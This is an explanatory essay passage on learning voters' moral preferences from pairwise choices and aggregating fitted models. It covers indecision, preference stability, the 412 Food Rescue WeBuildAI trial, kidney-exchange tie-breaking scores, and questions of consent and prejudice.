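She must tell the computer who should get the first parcel. Equality favours her cousin by 1 if the second parcel goes to the stranger, and the stranger by 1 if it goes to her cousin. She has no reason to expect one more than the other, so these effects cancel out and she chooses her cousin because she mildly prefers family. The same happens with the second parcel. From her answers, the computer infers that she wants both parcels to go to her cousin, a result worth 0.10 to her when she could have had 0.95.

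Asking her again would only increase the computer's confidence in its estimate. Flanigan and Si call a priority *perfectly inseparable* if the gap favours y by a fixed amount for half of all decision rules and favours z by the same amount for the other half. They prove that a voter with such a priority answers pairwise comparisons just like a voter without it, except perhaps for the amount of noise. Her answers are compatible with any weight on that priority that is at least 0 and less than 1. Even if the computer were programmed to allow for the priority, it could not estimate the weight from these answers.

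If the balance is not exact, the priority does affect her answers, but the computer may extrapolate wrongly from them. Suppose another voter wants the cousin to get 55% of the parcels and the stranger 45%, and scores a decision rule by the negative sum of the squared differences from these targets. With two parcels, giving one to each person scores −0.005, giving both to the cousin scores −0.405, and giving both to the stranger scores −0.605. Giving one parcel to the cousin is therefore better by 0.6 if the other goes to the stranger, but worse by 0.4 if the other also goes to the cousin. If she averages these two differences, she favours the cousin by 0.1 each time she is asked. The computer's model then fits her answers perfectly, but it gives the cousin every parcel instead of 55% of them.

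The theorem assumes that a voter gives equal consideration to everything the machine might do elsewhere, but real voters may have expectations about what it will do. Someone who suspects that carmakers protect their customers might spare pedestrians in every question to compensate. Her answers would then show some sign of her concern for equality, but a weighted sum would represent it as a preference for pedestrians. Flanigan and Si cite research showing that people care about fair distribution and fair procedures, but they don't measure how many voters hold inseparable priorities strongly enough to cause serious errors.

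A different kind of question could reveal the preferences that a forced choice leaves out. The computer could ask in how many of 100 similar crashes the car should spare the pedestrians, and a voter who wants equality could say 50. Asking voters to describe their priorities in words, as Flanigan and Si propose, could also help, although "share the harm equally" could reasonably be translated into several different formulas.

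A weighted sum could not carry out her wishes even with the right formula, because it would send both parcels to the same person unless the parcels differed in some feature. The machine would have to keep a record of earlier decisions, as Sequential Phragmén does, but for the people affected instead of the voters.

### When both sides have strong support

A voter whose priorities are all separable may still be unable to choose. Asked whether a trolley should spare her mother or 1,000 strangers, she may feel strongly about both. A weighted sum subtracts one side's support from the other's. Flanigan and Si keep the two scores apart. The score for y adds up the weighted gaps of all the priorities that favour y, and the score for z does the same for z. From these they calculate

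total evidence = score for y + score for z

net evidence = score for y − score for z

The voter is *indifferent* if the total is below a threshold. She is in *conflict* if the total reaches the threshold but the net evidence, ignoring its sign, is less than a set fraction of the total. Otherwise she has a *preference*. The scores in the table are invented, and the threshold and the fraction are both 0.25.

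| Choice | Score for first | Score for second | Total | Net | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her mother or 1,000 strangers | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | Conflict |
| Her mother or 500 strangers | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Conflict |
| An old sandwich or a plastic bag | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | Indifference |
| 1,000 strangers or one stranger | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Preference |

A model that uses only the net evidence predicts a 50–50 choice for both the mother and the sandwich. But the voter would happily let a coin flip decide about the sandwich, and might find it appalling to let one decide about her mother. The two cases also differ in the second row, where halving the number of strangers moves the net evidence in her mother's favour, but not by enough to end the conflict.

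A forced choice between two outcomes doesn't record indecision, which people seem to experience. Of 20 people interviewed about kidney allocation, 18 showed some sign of it in at least one of three choices.

### What undecided people do when they have to choose

If undecided voters answered at random when forced to choose, their answers would add noise but no bias. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested this with 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin, and another group of 60 had to pick a patient. The table shows the total votes across all the questions. The "majority patient" is the one who got more votes on a given question.

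| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | Not offered |

The majority patient got 83% of the votes in the forced group. In the group that could flip a coin, the majority patient's share was 89% if the flips are ignored and 77% if each flip counts as half a vote for each patient. McElfresh and colleagues found that both shares differ significantly from the forced result. If the two groups held similar views, about 71% of the coin-flippers would have chosen the majority patient when forced to choose, so many of them evidently leaned one way but preferred not to act on it.

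A tiny difference between patients can produce such a lean. When two patients were identical except that one had three drinks a week and the other four, the overwhelming majority of people who had to choose gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When people could flip a coin instead, most did. A model fitted to the forced answers would treat one drink a week as enough to decide who gets a kidney, and an electorate of such models would pick the lighter drinker almost unanimously. McElfresh and colleagues suggest that forcing people to choose may therefore bias the data against patients who drink more than average.

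Allowing a coin flip as a third option creates a problem for the voting rule, which they illustrate with an imaginary vote among 16 people. When everyone must choose X or Y, X wins by 10 to 6. When people may also choose the coin flip, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5, and 7 people are undecided. Splitting each undecided vote equally between X and Y makes Y the winner by 8.5 to 7.5. Treating the coin flip as an alternative in its own right makes it the winner under plurality. Which count is right depends on why people are undecided.

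McElfresh and colleagues compared several possible reasons why people flip a coin instead of choosing between two kidney patients. They used 40 answers from each of 132 people who had the option to flip. They left out 26 people who never flipped. For everyone else, they fitted each model to half of the answers and tested it on the rest. In the table, "value" means the utility the model assigns to a patient.

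| When the person flips a coin | People for whom this model predicted best |
|---|---|
| The patients' values are close | 29 |
| Both values are high | 22 |
| The values are far apart | 11 |
| Both values are low | 8 |
| Neither patient is better on every feature | 0 |
| No special rule (neural network) | 30 |
| No special rule (logistic model or random choice) | 6 |

No single reason explains everyone's indecision, and closeness between the options, the reason researchers usually assume, gave the best predictions for only 27% of people. The evidence for any one person is weak, because the models had only 20 answers to learn from and even the better ones typically gave a test answer a probability of about 43%, compared with 41% for the logistic model and 33% for guessing among three responses. The result also doesn't explain why some people would flip a coin when one patient seems much better,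 a choice that McElfresh and colleagues find surprising.

### What forced answers do to the fitted weights

Flanigan and Si measured the loss from forced answers by simulating people whose true weights they knew. They used 40 sets of weights on five features, and the task was to choose one of five candidates. They selected the questions by Bayesian active learning, assuming an ordinary logistic model. When the simulated people were indifferent or conflicted, they answered using one of three habits. The table gives each loss as a share of the difference in utility between the best and worst candidates.

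| What undecided people did | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tossed a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Followed the most important feature that gave a clear answer | 1.1% | 17% |
| Chose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The fitted weights were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Tossing a coin produced no consistent bias. Following the most important feature inflated that feature's weight in 38 of the 40 simulations, and choosing similar candidates shifted the weights towards the person's own features in 35.

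The low average losses are reassuring for a designer who only needs good decisions in typical cases. But they are calculated by adding all the priorities into a single utility score, which a person torn between those priorities cannot do. If the scores for her mother and for the strangers are both 0.4, sparing either one counts as no loss.

Voters' preferences for people like themselves would cancel out in an election only if the electorate resembled the people affected, but women were a minority of the Moral Machine's users.

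### Letting voters say they cannot decide

The simplest way to avoid distorted answers is to let people skip a question, but discarding the skipped questions creates another bias, because the questions that remain are the ones people found easy and don't represent the rest. In further simulations with 100 questions each, Flanigan and Si compared discarding the skipped questions with using them. They also included a benchmark in which people always chose and the computer's model of their choices was exactly right.

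With both thresholds at 0.4, the total error in the weights after 100 questions (out of a possible 2) was 0.34 when the computer discarded indecision, 0.16 in the benchmark and 0.014 when the computer used indecision as information. When it used indecision, the error fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions. With both thresholds at 0.6, the error was 0.62 when the computer discarded indecision and 0.012 when it used it.

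The gain over the benchmark is more surprising, because the benchmark's forced answers contain no distortion. "I can't decide" narrows down the weights from both directions, as in the earlier example of one child against two adults. Distinguishing conflict from indifference added almost nothing, so a single "can't decide" button would be enough. The computer could also estimate the thresholds along with the weights, instead of being given them beforehand, with almost no loss of speed.

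These conditions are favourable because the simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some noise, and the computer was given the form of the model behind it. Flanigan and Si warn that real people may press the "can't decide" button to avoid the effort of deciding, and that the gain may be smaller if the computer doesn't choose the questions. When the thresholds were so high that most questions left people undecided, the benchmark did better. The button also helps only with fitting the models, so the designer of the voting rule must still determine what to do when the models predict that many voters could not decide.

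### The same question on another day

Nearly every study in the earlier sections questioned each person once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) repeated questions across up to ten sessions, held five days a week for two weeks. One study had 30 participants and another had 82. In each session, participants made 60 choices between two kidney patients. Six of these choices appeared in every session, and in the larger study they appeared twice per session. The researchers designed three of the six to be controversial and three to be easy. They varied the order of the patients and features to make the repetition harder to notice.

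Stability here means the share of a person's answers to a repeated question that matched her more frequent choice. In the larger study, it was at least 99% for the easy questions and 86% to 88% for the controversial ones. Across both studies, people departed from their usual answer to controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time. The standard deviation was 14 to 15 percentage points, so some people were far less consistent than others.

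With a score of 86%, two answers by the same person to the same question differ more than 14% of the time, because either one can be the unusual answer. The averages and standard deviations in the larger study suggest that two answers to a controversial question would differ about one time in five. Few of these changes can have been accidental, because participants in that study had to confirm each choice, and on each repeated question they went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

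Boerstler and colleagues studied how stable individuals' choices are, not group decisions, but their figures allow a rough estimate for a close vote. On one question, the 82 participants favoured one patient by 53% to 47%. If each participant voted once and their day-to-day changes were independent, the other patient would win about 15% of the time, and the vote would be tied another 10% of the time.

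### Error or a change of mind

The title of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) gives the two ways to interpret such results. If the changes are noise, the voter has stable weights and her answers vary randomly around them. A random utility model allows for this and predicts that she will be less consistent on close questions. In that case, her old answers should count as much as her recent ones. Repeated questions also help in fitting the model, because they show directly how consistent she is. A single session may not show this, because when some set of weights fits all her answers perfectly, the answers don't determine how large the weights are.

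If a voter has changed her mind, a model fitted to all her answers mixes her old view with her new one and may represent neither. The computer should then give more weight to recent answers and question her again from time to time. If her views have not changed, this weighting makes the result less precise. Suppose she completes ten sessions of 60 questions, and each session counts twice as much as the one before. The result is then only about as precise as one from 180 equally weighted answers, although she gave 600.

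The stability score cannot distinguish the two readings. A voter who chooses patient A in her first six sessions and patient B in her last four scores 60%, and so does a voter who switches back and forth but chooses A six times out of ten. The order of the answers is more informative. If six As and four Bs came in random order, there would be exactly one switch only about 1% of the time, so a single switch would be good evidence that the voter changed her mind.

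Boerstler and colleagues also fitted models to separate sessions and found that the models' predictions differed significantly, which they take as a sign that participants may change how they decide. Participants could do so because they have reconsidered their views, or because they are tired or looking for shortcuts after hundreds of similar questions.

Their clearest finding about the causes is that people gave less stable answers to questions they found difficult and, to a lesser extent, to questions that took them longer. This suggests a third reading, that these voters are conflicted but have to choose anyway. Such a voter has no fixed preference for averaging to recover, and her latest answer is no more authoritative than her first. If she keeps changing her answer to the same question, the computer could record her as undecided, even if she had no option to say so.

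## Trials with food donations and kidney transplants, and the authority of a predicted vote

A voter who changes her answer from day to day may not think that the model that votes on her behalf reflects her views. Researchers can check this by showing her the model, as they did in a project with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh.

Shops and other donors call 412 Food Rescue when they have surplus food. A dispatcher picks an organization to receive it, such as a shelter or a food pantry, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day, one dispatcher has more than 100 donations to place. Dispatchers often chose whichever organization was convenient, and 20% of the organizations received 70% of the donations. 412 Food Rescue wanted an algorithm that would save the dispatchers work and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how to weigh a recipient's need against the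 length of the drive.

### Building the voters

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, put this question to 23 voters: three staff members, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors. Seven features described each possible recipient: the travel time from the donor, the number of clients, the income, poverty rate and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood, the time since the last donation, and the number of donations in the past three months. The eighth feature was whether the food was a common type, such as bread. The researchers took the features from earlier interviews with people in the same groups.

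In the first session, each voter answered 40 to 50 random questions about which of two organizations should get a donation. The researchers fitted a Thurstone-Mosteller model with a weighted sum of features to each voter's answers. Thirteen voters later answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models. Several voters preferred medium-sized organizations to both small and large ones, which a weighted sum cannot express. Adding squared features captured this pattern better but slightly lowered overall accuracy, probably because the voters had given too few answers to fit the extra weights.

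Fifteen voters also wrote their own rules by assigning points to each feature. The researchers tested both kinds of model by asking the voters 50 new questions. Among the 14 voters with complete results, the fitted models predicted between 56% and 94% of a voter's answers, with an average of 83%. The voters' own rules averaged 78%. Kahng and colleagues, who worked on the same project, put the accuracy at about 90%, which is higher than the 86% average that would have resulted from using the better model for each voter.

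### Seeing one's own model

The researchers showed each of the 15 voters graphs of both models, along with every test question on which the models gave different answers from each other or from the voter. Ten voters chose the fitted model and five chose their own rules.

The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rules over the fitted model, although the rules predicted only 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He thought that a policy should follow from principles, and he did not trust his answers about particular pairs. A staff member's rules also conflicted with her answers, because the rules favoured poor neighbourhoods and she 
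favoured short drives when comparing pairs. She kept the fitted model because she judged that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice.

Held-out accuracy cannot show which of them chose correctly, because it is measured partly against answers the director had rejected. Writing rules also changed some voters' answers. One volunteer had sometimes favoured small organizations and sometimes large ones, but decided while writing her rules that size should not matter.

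Voters also saw the average model of each group. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely, and one staff member began to question how much weight she herself gave to travel time. A volunteer noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, but she trusted the organization less. She could not tell whether the other voters had put as much thought into their models as she had.

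Her reaction was unusual. All 15 participants who completed the project said that the organization's openness and concern for fairness had increased their trust in it and in the algorithm. But they had volunteered, and they gave these opinions to the researchers who had built the system.

### Deciding old donations again

For each donation, every voter's model ranks the eligible organizations, and the system combines the rankings with the Borda count, which is robust to prediction errors. The system weights votes by the voter's role, as all but one of the participants thought it should. On average, participants gave 46% of the vote to staff, 24% to recipients, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. The study had only three staff members, so each has about 15% of the vote, five times the share of a person from a recipient organization.

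Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had placed over five months in 2018. The table compares the results. The Gini index is 0 if every organization receives the same number of donations and 100 if one organization receives them all.

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations for the half that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
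| Most donations to one organization | 59 | 20 |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, yet shortened the typical drive. Choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32, so the algorithm came fairly close to the most even distribution that opening hours and types of food allow.

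These results are good evidence that the algorithm can serve the organization's aims better than hurried dispatchers do. They are weaker evidence for voting, because the only other benchmark was random choice. A single formula that rewarded need, short drives and a long wait since the last donation might have done equally well. The simulation also could not include everything a dispatcher knows. One staff member gave the example of a recipient who loves peaches and bakes peach pies.

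By 2019, the researchers had connected the system to the software that 412 Food Rescue used to manage its contacts, and participants had tried it on a researcher's laptop. Lee and colleagues said their next step was to use it in the field. Their results therefore come from past donations and interviews rather than from deliveries made on the algorithm's advice.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

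Some people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is not compatible. In a kidney exchange, two such pairs can trade, with each pair's donor giving a kidney to the other pair's patient. Three or more pairs can also trade in a cycle. A computer searches for the set of trades that allows the most transplants, and several sets may tie.

Most kidney exchanges give weights to possible transplants. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) note that committees often set these weights in an ad hoc and opaque way. The researchers wanted to derive the weights from people's moral judgments instead and use them only to break ties.

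They began by asking 100 online workers to name four attributes that a policy for allocating kidneys ought to consider and four that it ought not to. The three most popular categories were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. Another 289 workers then compared eight types of patient, which combined two ages, two levels of drinking before diagnosis, and the presence or absence of skin cancer in remission. Each worker answered all 28 possible questions, so the researchers did not have to predict any missing answers. They also did not fit a model to each person. They gave each type of patient a single score, p, using the *Bradley-Terry model*, which is the Plackett-Luce model for pairs:

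P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

| Age | Drinks | Skin cancer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 a month | No | 1.000 |
| 30 | 1 a month | In remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | 5 a day | No | 0.103 |
| 70 | 1 a month | No | 0.070 |
| 30 | 5 a day | In remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | 1 a month | In remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | 5 a day | No | 0.011 |
| 70 | 5 a day | In remission | 0.003 |

The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It then searches the sets of trades that reach this number for the one whose patients have the highest total score. The researchers did not use the scores to choose between different numbers of patients, because the workers had never compared, for example, two patients of one type with three of another.

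In simulations covering five years, the algorithm matched about 62% of pairs whether or not it used the scores. With the scores, it matched patients of the top type nearly twice as often as those of the bottom type. Nearly all of this difference was among pairs who are hard to match because of their blood types, such as those with a type O patient, who can receive a kidney only from a type O donor.

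### Why nine to one does not mean nine times the value

If people prefer one patient to another 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives the first patient nine times the second's score, because 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The first patient is not necessarily worth nine times as much, and Noothigattu and colleagues warned against reading such probabilities that way. If two patients were identical except that one would live a week longer, nearly everybody might choose the one who would live longer, and her score would then be many times the other's.

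Freedman and colleagues raise this objection against their own scores. The top type scores more than four times as much as the second, but they say this does not make saving a patient of the top type more than four times as important. An algorithm that simply maximized the total score would save one patient of the top type rather than four of the second, whose scores add up to only 0.94. Their algorithm avoids this by putting the number of transplants first.

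The size of the scores can still matter in a tie. Suppose one set of trades would save a patient of the top type and one of the bottom type, and another would save one patient each of the second and third types. The first set totals 1.003 and the second 0.339, so the algorithm picks the first. Freedman and colleagues also tried weights that keep the same order but fall in equal steps, from 1, 0.999 and 0.998 down to 0.993. With these weights, the totals are 1.993 and 1.997, so the algorithm picks the second set.

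When they repeated the simulations with these weights, the algorithm matched each type of patient about as often as before. The objection is correct, but it made little difference here because the scores only broke ties. It would matter much more in a system that could choose one patient over several.

Freedman and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They want more detailed descriptions of patients, expert advice for whoever makes the judgments, and representatives of patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff.

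### Asking people to explain their choices

The workers in that study chose patients without giving reasons. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public while they decided which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants ranked the patients' features by importance, ignored some to make the choice easier, or gave points to each patient. Ten used thresholds or other adjustments that a plain weighted sum cannot represent. Four changed an opinion during the interview. Six expressed doubt about their decisions, and some of them said that more information about the patients might change their minds.

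When asked about using AI for such decisions, 13 of the 20 people said it could be useful, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. The same person can hold both views. Twenty people are too few to estimate how common either view is.

Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should reach the same decisions as the person and reach them in the same way. A voting rule uses only the decisions, but a patient who is passed over for a kidney can reasonably ask why. If the model matches people's choices by using different reasons, the explanation it gives her will be false. Keswani and colleagues cite research which found that people expect an AI system to justify its moral decisions as fully as a human would.

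### Consent to a vote one never cast

In neither trial did a predicted vote decide anything by itself. The kidney scores remained in simulations. In the food project, the system shows a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organizations, and the dispatcher chooses. Nearly all the participants were glad that a person made the final decision. As long as the vote is only advice, the dispatcher is responsible for the result, and the vote needs little authority of its own. (A dispatcher with 100 donations to place may start accepting the first suggestion every time, and then the vote decides in practice.)

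If nobody reviews the result, it is harder to justify accepting it. A voter who answers 100 questions has not agreed to the vote her model predicts for the next one. Kahng and colleagues concede that consulting the voters on every decision would be ideal, and describe the models as a proxy.

A defender can reply that people often authorize votes they do not cast themselves. Shareholders accept the votes of proxies they appoint, and citizens accept laws from a parliament they elected. This reply works fairly well for the 15 people in Pittsburgh who inspected two models and chose one, but not for the 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, who had no similar chance to approve or reject the models that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to their answers.

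A willing voter can consent only for herself. The people who eat the donated food did not vote, partly because 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them. Lee and colleagues relied on staff at the recipient organizations to represent these clients, and planned to include the clients themselves later. Kidney patients are in a similar position if online workers rank them. The workers' consent gives a patient no reason to accept a lower place, so any authority over her must come from another source, such as a public body that adopted the procedure and is accountable for it. The committees that currently set the weights need the same kind of authority, and if their reasons are opaque, a published survey would at least be easier to challenge.

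### What the voters know

Freedman and colleagues point out that the online workers they surveyed may not represent the general population and had no expert advice, for example about the prospects of a patient whose skin cancer is in remission. The workers spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, or about 15 seconds per question.

The workers' individual mistakes, such as misreading a question or clicking too quickly, may cancel out. Conitzer and colleagues suggested that a combined judgment might be morally better than any one person's. But a mistake that most workers shared, such as overestimating the danger of skin cancer in remission, would remain in the scores.

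A better remedy is to ask people who know the subject, as Lee and colleagues did, but such people often have a stake in the result. A food pantry in a poor area would gain from a model that puts great weight on poverty, and it would gain with every donation because its location is fixed. Lee and colleagues think manipulation is unlikely because each model affects many unpredictable decisions. That argument is convincing for features that change, such as the date of the last donation, but less so for those that stay the same. Their system has a better protection, which is that one person from a recipient organization has only about 3% of the vote.

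Freedman and colleagues doubt that medical training helps anyone judge how much it should matter that a patient has small children. A sensible division of labor would let doctors provide the facts about survival and a wider group decide how much each fact should count.

### Prejudice and the limits of the law

Even well-informed voters may be prejudiced. In The Outline's *What would the average human do?*, Cornell law professor James Grimmelmann argues that learning from a crowd does not make a machine ethical, and that it can only be as ethical as the people it learns from. The magazine asked Ariel Procaccia, one of the researchers behind the Moral Machine voting system, whom the system would kill. The system would kill a homeless person to save someone with a home, and a criminal to save someone who is not.

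Procaccia replied that democracy has flaws but works overall, and that people will judge the research by whether they think democracy is the right approach. The comparison is incomplete, because most democracies have constitutions and courts that limit what a majority can decide and protect people whom voters dislike. A plain vote based on predicted preferences has no such protection.

Supporters of virtual democracy can put the law first, as Noothigattu and colleagues do. Lee and colleagues suggest using *public reason*, the idea that rules binding everyone must rest on principles everyone could accept, to limit participation, but they leave open who would set the limits. The Outline notes that the German guidelines for self-driving cars would rule out the Moral Machine system because the system considers characteristics such as age and gender.

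This reply is strong where clear rules exist, but a system may need protection before legislators have written any. Freedman and colleagues tried another filter. They asked people beforehand what should count, and kept only categories that more people wanted to include than to exclude. Such a filter cannot reliably remove prejudices that many people share. Criminal record passed it, with nine people in favour and four against, and dropped out only because other categories were more popular.

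### No chance to argue

In an ordinary vote, people can hear arguments before they decide. In the Pittsburgh trial, the questions prompted participants to reflect by moving back and forth between particular cases and general rules, a process that philosophers call *reflective equilibrium* when it leads to a coherent set of beliefs. Some participants then reconsidered their views after seeing what the other groups wanted.

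But this took four or five sessions for each participant over a year, which would be hard to offer to a million people. Most of the reflection also took place in private sessions with a researcher, where participants didn't have to answer anyone who disagreed with them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a system for sharply divided voters might also need a public forum.

Four of Keswani and colleagues' 20 participants changed an opinion during a single interview, so a model fitted at the start of such an interview could be out of date by the end. Lee and colleagues were considering an open system in which people could join at any time and update their models with new answers. Unless a voter who changes her mind updates her model, it will keep voting according to her old views.
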